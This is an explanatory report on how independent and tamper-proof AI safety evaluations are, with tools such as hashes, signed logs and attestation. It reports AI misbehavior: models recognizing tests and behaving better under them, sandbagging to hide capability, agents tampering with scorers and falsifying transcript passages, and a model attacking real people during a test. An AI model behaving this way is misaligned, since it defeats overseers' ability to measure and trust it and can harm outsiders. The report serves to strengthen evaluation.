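According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Its review confirmed that PIP had written procedures and a file describing an acceptable implant, but didn't catch that PIP was selling different ones. French inspectors found the unapproved gel in March 2010, after surgeons had noticed an unusual number of ruptures.

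The court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, and a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

The case doesn't show that TÜV's fee discouraged awkward questions, though it may have. The clearer problem is that TÜV relied on what PIP chose to show it, and an evaluator with no financial ties to PIP could have made the same mistake. EU device law now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. To test a chatbot, a notified body could open an ordinary customer account and send messages without telling the company.

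### What five sets of rules require

None of the rules that apply to AI evaluators, or might come to apply, goes as far as the Gujarat experiment.

| Rules | Who normally picks and pays | Main safeguard | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | The provider | Notified bodies can't help develop or market high-risk AI, or do consulting that conflicts with their role | The provider is the customer |
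| ISO/IEC 17025 | The laboratory's customer or owner | The laboratory must identify and reduce risks to its impartiality | A developer's own laboratory can qualify |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Outside evaluators, in addition to internal tests | Exceptions to the requirement |
| US court rules | Each side in the lawsuit | Disclosure of pay, and cross-examination | Each side can look for a favorable expert |
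| AEF-1 | Usually the developer | Pay can't depend on the findings | Evaluators may still want future work and access |

Article 31 also requires a notified body to be independent of the provider's competitors, since a rival could gain from a harsh assessment.

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, shows that a laboratory is competent and manages its conflicts of interest, but the laboratory need not be a separate company. If a customer supplies the sample, the laboratory must state that its results apply to the sample as received. A report on a chatbot would need a similar statement if the developer supplied a special version for testing.

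Developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about the qualifications and independence that evaluators need.

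Most US states forbid paying an expert witness only if the client wins. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, but they rarely do.

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for AI evaluators, published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the evaluation nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators are writing their own independence rules. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting, pending job offers, family ties and donors' investments in AI companies. A rule could cover each of these ties, but it would be much harder to write one that addresses an evaluator's hope of being invited back by the company.

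*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends stricter terms. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the developer, staff would wait before moving between auditors and developers, and auditors would avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI evaluators would find such a cap difficult to meet, because an evaluator with only five equal-paying clients gets 20% of its income from each.

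Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, paid for by AI developers and started by the Frontier Model Forum, their industry group. Evaluators would then no longer depend on the developer they were testing. But if the industry group also chose the evaluators, developers together would keep much of their influence.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

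Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit of a leading AI developer relies on the developer's word. At the lowest level, auditors mostly have "black-box" access, so they can send inputs and read outputs. With "white-box" access, they can also examine the model's internal numbers and calculations.

| Level | Typical work | What auditors take on trust | Rough cost |
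|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months of testing one system | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of testing, interviews and repeating some internal tests | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of monitoring, with white-box access to all models | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
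| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for developers of the most advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. At AAL-1, an auditor could report finding no evidence of a dangerous ability during three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, the auditor could also confirm that the company had run its internal tests as described and that customers were getting the version it had tested.

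In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible. To rule out hidden models, auditors would need a reliable account of how a developer uses all its computing power, which is difficult to produce. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has run, and tests for chip tampering. The tools for examining a model without exposing its secrets are immature. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware that protected both sides' information, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The organizational obstacles include finding enough qualified auditors, creating a body to oversee them, and funding AAL-3 audits without the developer's money. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if major investment began soon.

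The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are likely candidates to do such audits. That is a reason to check their cost estimates and their case for more auditing, but the levels are just as useful for describing what an auditor accepted without checking.

### What access evaluators get now

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and products that anybody can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. Developers decide who gets more access and in what form. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Brundage says of the companies, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that black-box access isn't enough for many rigorous audits and that researchers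 who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

According to a profile titled *METR*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to models and computing power. METR also tests models after release, when it no longer needs special permission.

Apollo Research, a UK organization that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in its own report on the model and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. So a developer that controls publication may still publish an unfavorable finding. But Apollo's finding concerned the early version, so it isn't direct evidence about the released one.

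Government institutes in the US and UK test some models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic said in September 2025 that they had let these institutes test versions with some safeguards removed, which ordinary users can't access. The institutes need the developers' cooperation, though not their money. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an arrangement in which a developer can have the company run tests and then choose whether to share the results with the US institute. A regulator that sees only shared results can't tell how many bad results developers kept private.

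*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) states that safety claims for AI systems rely entirely on tests by developers or by firms they select. That is roughly true of tests before release. After release, outsiders can contradict a developer's claims without its permission, as the ChatGPT Health study shows.

Several developers have called for evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks that these evaluators keep full editorial control and that their organizations have no other significant business with the developer. Working inside a company gives evaluators better access but may make them less willing to criticize people they see every day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating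 evaluators to reduce this problem. It also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence.

### The OpenAI dismissals

After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack.

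OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

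The three dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI gave its reason only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak says. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email, but that the company had granted that access for recruiting and hadn't acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify limiting outside auditors' access.

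OpenAI hasn't published the details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The dispute could affect evaluators' work either way. An evaluator inside a company depends on employees to explain the company's systems and point out relevant records, and employees may share less if they think they could be fired for it. A written agreement on who may tell the evaluator what, and how, would protect employees and make real breaches easier to identify.

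### The case for letting developers test

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They know which earlier versions failed and what each line of the system prompt is for. They can read internal logs and calculate the probability of a particular response, which outsiders may be unable to do. They can test an update the same afternoon, while an outside evaluation may take weeks. In-house testing also exposes company secrets to fewer people. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a way to complement internal tests "in appropriate contexts".

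Access is the weakest argument for having developers test their own models, because they decide how much access outsiders get. Their knowledge of the model is an advantage, but they can share much of it through documents and interviews. Familiarity can also make staff miss problems. Someone who has spent a year working on a symptom chatbot may unconsciously write test messages in the words it handles best.

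Speed is the strongest argument for letting developers run their own tests, since nobody could bring in an outside team for every small update. But outsiders don't have to repeat every test. In Gujarat, the engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings. A developer can also pay for a test without controlling it, as IDx did with the trial of its eye-screening software. For most products, it makes sense for the developer to run the routine tests and for an outsider to repeat a random sample of them and run the final test before release.

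### The 520 conversations

The example test record does badly on every part except access.

| Part of independence | What the company's file shows | A practical improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company paid its own staff | A hospital group that may recommend the chatbot pays for a second test |
| Selection | The company chose who ran the test | The hospital group picks the evaluator |
| Test design | Staff wrote the messages and the company chose the scorer | Outside physicians write new messages and define "dangerous" |
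| Access | Staff had full access | The evaluator gets the same version, settings and system prompt |
| Publication | The company decides what to release | The company registers each test in advance and agrees to release every result |
| Shares and other ties | Nothing about shares or bonuses | Everyone involved declares them |

The company could fill in the last row in a day. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for reporting such details, including how a developer selected the evaluator, what it paid and how much access it gave.

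In a US court, a company's control over its own test would mostly affect how much weight the evidence gets, because the plaintiff's lawyer can question the company's expert about it. The FDA routinely accepts studies that manufacturers pay for, but it would want to know why nobody outside the company had set the correct answers. A European notified body can have more tests run, although the company chose that body and pays its fees.

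If the company can make only one improvement, it should have outside physicians write 299 new messages and score the responses without knowing which version of the chatbot produced them. That is enough messages to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 if no response fails. The physicians could also check the company's scoring model by rescoring the 520 saved responses, but only the new messages would show how the chatbot responds to symptoms that the company's staff hadn't thought of.

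## Whether the test or its record was tampered with

An honest evaluator can still publish a wrong figure if somebody changed the model, the test messages or the scores. A chain of custody records what a tester examined and who handled the results, and shows that nobody altered them. Police keep one for a blood sample by sealing the bag and signing for it each time it changes hands. For a chatbot, the record covers every step from the model version to the published number of failures. Three parties could change the result.

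| Step | The developer could | The evaluator could | The model under test could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the version | Supply a specially tuned version | Test an old version or use the wrong settings | Do nothing |
| Choosing the messages | Train the model on them | Leak them or leave out hard ones | Do nothing |
| Collecting responses | Repeat a message until the response is safe | Invent or copy responses | Behave differently because it recognizes a test |
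| Scoring | Loosen the scoring instructions | Change the marks | Influence the scorer |
| Reporting | Withhold the result | Leave out failures | Alter any records it can reach |

The invented company was both the developer and the evaluator, so its staff could have done anything in the first two columns.

### A version other than the one on sale

In April 2025 Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick and announced a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. But the score belonged to what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", which Meta hadn't released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. The version that people could download later ranked 32nd. The experimental version's score was poor evidence about the released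 version, even though the votes were real.

Knowing a model's exact weights may not be enough to identify what a test covered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic therefore specifies which product it used for each evaluation. Without that information, a reader couldn't tell whether a low rate of harmful responses came from the model or from the safeguards.

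Volkswagen sold the same diesel cars that laboratories tested, but programmed them to behave differently during emissions tests. The software detected a test from signals such as the speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving two Volkswagen models on roads with measuring equipment on board, and US regulators publicly accused the company in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. More laboratory tests would have made the false result look more certain, because the cars would have passed every time.

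### Invented data and missing results

In February 2024 the FDA warned device manufacturers that it was receiving more submissions with unreliable data from outside laboratories, many of them in China and India. Some laboratories had fabricated data or copied it from submissions for other devices. That September the agency sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Technology Testing and the Sanitation and Environmental Technology Institute of Soochow University. In May 2025 it announced that it would reject all study data from both until they fixed the problems, including data submitted by manufacturers that had hired them in good faith.

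Invented chatbot data can leave traces. At normal temperature settings, a chatbot's longer responses to different messages should almost never match word for word, so a reviewer who finds 30 identical ones among the 520 should ask why. If the company rents its models, the supplier's bill provides an independent count of the requests. It should show at least 1,040, with 520 to the chatbot and 520 to the scoring model. A bill for 10,400 would suggest the company ran the test ten times.

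Staff can also produce a misleading result from real data by choosing what to report. For example, they might label a dangerous response a technical error, delete it and run another conversation in its place. If a chatbot fails once in every 200 conversations on average, it has a 7% chance of completing 520 conversations without a failure. If staff can delete and replace up to two failures, the chance of reporting no failures rises to 52%. To prevent this, the company should define technical errors before the test and report every conversation it excludes.

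A company can also test several versions of a model and choose which score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities, reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before it released Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. But if a company tests 27 equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high by about two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error). Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

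### Test items in the training data

Developers can spoil a test by accident if they train a model on web pages that include the test's questions and answers. This is called data contamination, and it can let a model score well from memory. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new math problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, though the most advanced ones showed little difference. Models with larger gaps tended to assign higher probabilities to the exact text of the public problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorized the test.

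The invented company never published its 520 messages, but they could still have leaked. If the company rents the underlying model, its contract determines whether the supplier may keep the messages and train on them. Staff may also have pasted some of them into the system prompt as examples of what to watch for. The company should forbid its supplier from training on test messages, and keep a fresh set that it doesn't send to any model until the final test.

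### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. It can have the same effect as Volkswagen's software even if nobody programmed it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

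A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the symptom chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 100 real emergencies but recognizes 90% of test messages and answers all of those safely. If *q* is the share of test messages it recognizes and *p* is its real failure rate, its failure rate in the test is

(1 − *q*) × *p*

which here is one in 1,000. It would complete 520 conversations without a failure 59% of the time. A million test conversations would produce about 1,000 failures and a very precise estimate that is ten times too low. If the chatbot recognized every test message, no number of trials would produce a failure. The company could correct for this if it knew *q*, but *q* is hard to measure because a model doesn't always write down what it has recognized.

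Evaluation awareness has already made one large improvement hard to interpret. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and the newer Opus 5.5 in none.

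That would normally be strong evidence that the newer models are better aligned, meaning they act more as their developers intend. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. The newer models may have held back because they suspected a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

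Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and in 32% it attempted the final stage of an attack. It might have been more careful if it had treated the targets as real. But a model can be wrong about whether its targets are real, as Mythos 5 was in July when it described the real people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behavior deserves less trust in that case, because it may depend on the model's suspicion that the situation is simulated.

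Anthropic also checks a model's internal activity for recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found recognition of a test appeared to affect a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures don't show whether the choices made the model look safer or less safe, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behavior.

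Researchers with access to a model's internals can directly investigate whether recognizing a test changes its behavior. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehavior became more common. Testers without such access can try to make their tests more realistic. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some of their analysis because it recognized the simulation too often, and they are working on making their tests more realistic.

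### Deliberate underperformance and interference

Some tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. A clean result means the model failed the task, so a model could get one by hiding its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2024 Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with a document indicating that they would lose their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well.

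Developers can also cause underperformance by training or instructing a model to do badly on chosen subjects. The invented company would have a motive to do this if it wanted to argue that its chatbot couldn't diagnose anything and therefore wasn't a medical device.

Testers don't yet have a reliable way to catch sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a UK AISI team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Extra training was the most effective way to bring out hidden ability, and a single correct example of the task restored full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

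Anthropic reports that it found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1's use inside the company. That is some reassurance, but Anthropic also ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. UK AISI adds that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its own tests might not catch this.

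A model that can use a computer may also be able to interfere with the test. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations tried to trick or tamper with the automated scorer, though OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this didn't improve their scores. Investigators from METR and the research group Redwood found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined from the agents involved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

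A transcript of an agent's test is good evidence only if the tester kept it where the agent couldn't change it. The scorer needs the same protection.

### Hashes and signed logs

A cryptographic hash, the basic tool for detecting changes to a file, is a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. If somebody changes one grade in the file from "dangerous" to "not dangerous", the hash will look completely different. A matching hash therefore shows that two files are the same, but it doesn't show who made them or whether their contents are true.

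A company can use a hash to prove that it chose its messages before the test, without revealing them early. It publishes the hash beforehand, and a reviewer later checks that the message file produces the same hash. A hash alone doesn't hide information that outsiders can guess. If the company published a hash of just the number of failures, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 520 and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

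A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file, and an outside time-stamping service can show that the file existed by a certain date. For a log, the company can also link the entries. If *eₙ* is entry number *n*, its hash is

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ*₋₁, *eₙ*)

where H is the hash function and *hₙ*₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. Changing entry 40 then changes every hash from the 40th to the last. The company could recalculate all of them, so it should send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. Hashing 520 short conversations takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second, and some time-stamping services are free.

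US federal courts already accept hashes for the limited purpose of authenticating copied electronic data. Since 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) has let a party authenticate such copies with a written certification, typically based on matching hashes.

A linked log also can't be used to detect a conversation that was never recorded in it. The company should number each attempt before sending the message, so that deleting a failed conversation leaves a gap in the numbering. It should then compare the total with its supplier's bill.

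An intact record can still describe a poor test. If the scoring model misses a dangerous response, the hash can only show that nobody changed the wrong score. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log needs both the right legal categories and the relationships between events to support findings about particular events. Making the log tamper-evident doesn't supply either. For example, a court may want to know whether the plaintiff used the version that the company had tested. Even an unaltered log of the 520 conversations can't settle that unless another record shows which version was serving customers that day.

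### The FDA's rules on electronic records

The FDA's 1997 rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, rely more on office procedure than on cryptography. They cover electronic records that other FDA rules require companies to keep or submit, probably including a device maker's test results. A company must limit access to authorized people, validate its record-keeping software and keep an audit trail that automatically logs every entry, change and deletion with its date and time. A correction may not hide the earlier entry. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval or review.

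In 2003 the FDA said it would generally not enforce some of these requirements, including those for audit trails and validation, though other rules can still require them. An audit trail's reliability also depends on how well the company controls its system. An administrator who can switch the trail off, or staff who share one password, could defeat it. The trail also begins only when somebody enters the data, so it can't expose a laboratory that invents a result and enters it once.

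For the symptom chatbot, an audit trail would show whether anyone had changed the scoring model's marks, when, and what the original marks were. If a physician corrected a wrong mark, the file would keep both versions, which would protect an honest company from suspicion that it had edited its results.

### Whether customers get the tested model

The hash of a model file is useful only to someone who has the file. Customers of an online chatbot see only its responses, so they need another way to check which model is answering.

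One method is to compare many responses from the service with many from the original model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a statistical test that needed an average of about ten responses per prompt. They checked 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the responses from 11 differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released. A provider may have compressed the model to save money or changed a setting, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. But a measurable difference means that a safety result for the original weights may not apply to the service.

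The check is less effective against a provider that tries to evade it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) shows that comparing only text can fail to detect small changes or a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. A provider could also recognize an auditor's prompts and send those to the original model. Auditors should therefore write new prompts for each check and send them through ordinary customer accounts.

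A successful check also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change a system. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and automatically withdraw the finding when they change. For the chatbot, a new system prompt should be enough to suspend the claim based on the 520 conversations until the company tests again.

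### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the software includes the model's hash, an outsider can check that the model produced a particular response without needing a copy of the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs whole safety benchmarks this way on Llama 3.1, keeping the test questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the auditor.

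The slowdown is small. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured it on Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, and found that most ordinary language model requests took less than 7% longer. Requests involving large models or long texts barely slowed down.

Attestation requires trust in the manufacturer of the chip and in the chip's physical security. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The keys let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has when it runs the test in its own data center.

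A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in the chip. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights. For each response, it then produces a proof that those weights give that output for that input, and anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights. These proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (2024) reports that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 520 responses would take about 130 hours, and many commercial models are much larger. Newer methods may be faster.

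Neither attestation nor a proof of this kind automatically shows that a response was the first one generated. A chatbot can respond differently to the same message, so a developer could generate two responses to each message and submit a genuine proof for the better one. If the chatbot fails once in 200 times and the failures are spread evenly over the messages, this would give the chatbot a clean record in about 99% of tests. To prevent this, the developer has to fix the random numbers used to generate responses in advance, for instance by deriving them from numbers that a public source releases only after the test plan is final.

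### Protecting the 520 conversations

The company's file has no hashes, signatures or audit trail, so somebody could have changed a mark without leaving a trace in it. If the company hashes the file today, it can detect only later changes. It can look for other evidence of the original test, such as the supplier's bill and automatic backups from that week. It could also have the scoring model rate the saved responses again. A few different marks might be due to chance, but 20 new "dangerous" marks would need an explanation.

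In a US court, these gaps would mostly affect how much weight the record gets, because the threshold for authenticity is low. The FDA and a European notified body could ask for the original logs and would probably want a new test if the company couldn't produce them.

The chatbot had little opportunity to tamper because it only wrote text and couldn't edit the file, though a reassuring tone might have swayed the scoring model. Evaluation awareness is a more realistic concern. Staff may have written tidy, complete messages that resemble practice cases in medical textbooks, and the chatbot may answer those more carefully than a hurried message from someone in pain.

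The company can test for this by rewriting its 520 messages to look like real ones, with spelling mistakes and missing details, while keeping the symptoms the same. Suppose the chatbot gives no dangerous responses to the originals but 12 to the rewritten versions. If the two sets were equally likely to cause failures, there would be only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of all 12 falling in the rewritten set. The company still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had recognized the originals as a test or found them easier to understand. Either way, the original result wouldn't reliably predict how it responds to real users.

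For its next test, the company doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs, and if it rents its model it doesn't have the weights to produce them. It could do the following at little cost:

- Before the test, send a hash of the messages, scoring instructions, exclusion rules and planned number of trials to an outside time-stamping service.
- During the test, copy every numbered attempt, including errors, to a log that an outside party controls.
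- Afterward, have somebody outside the company recount the failures from that log and compare the number of requests with the supplier's bill.
- Once the chatbot is on sale, have an outsider send new messages of the same kinds from an ordinary customer account, without telling the company when.
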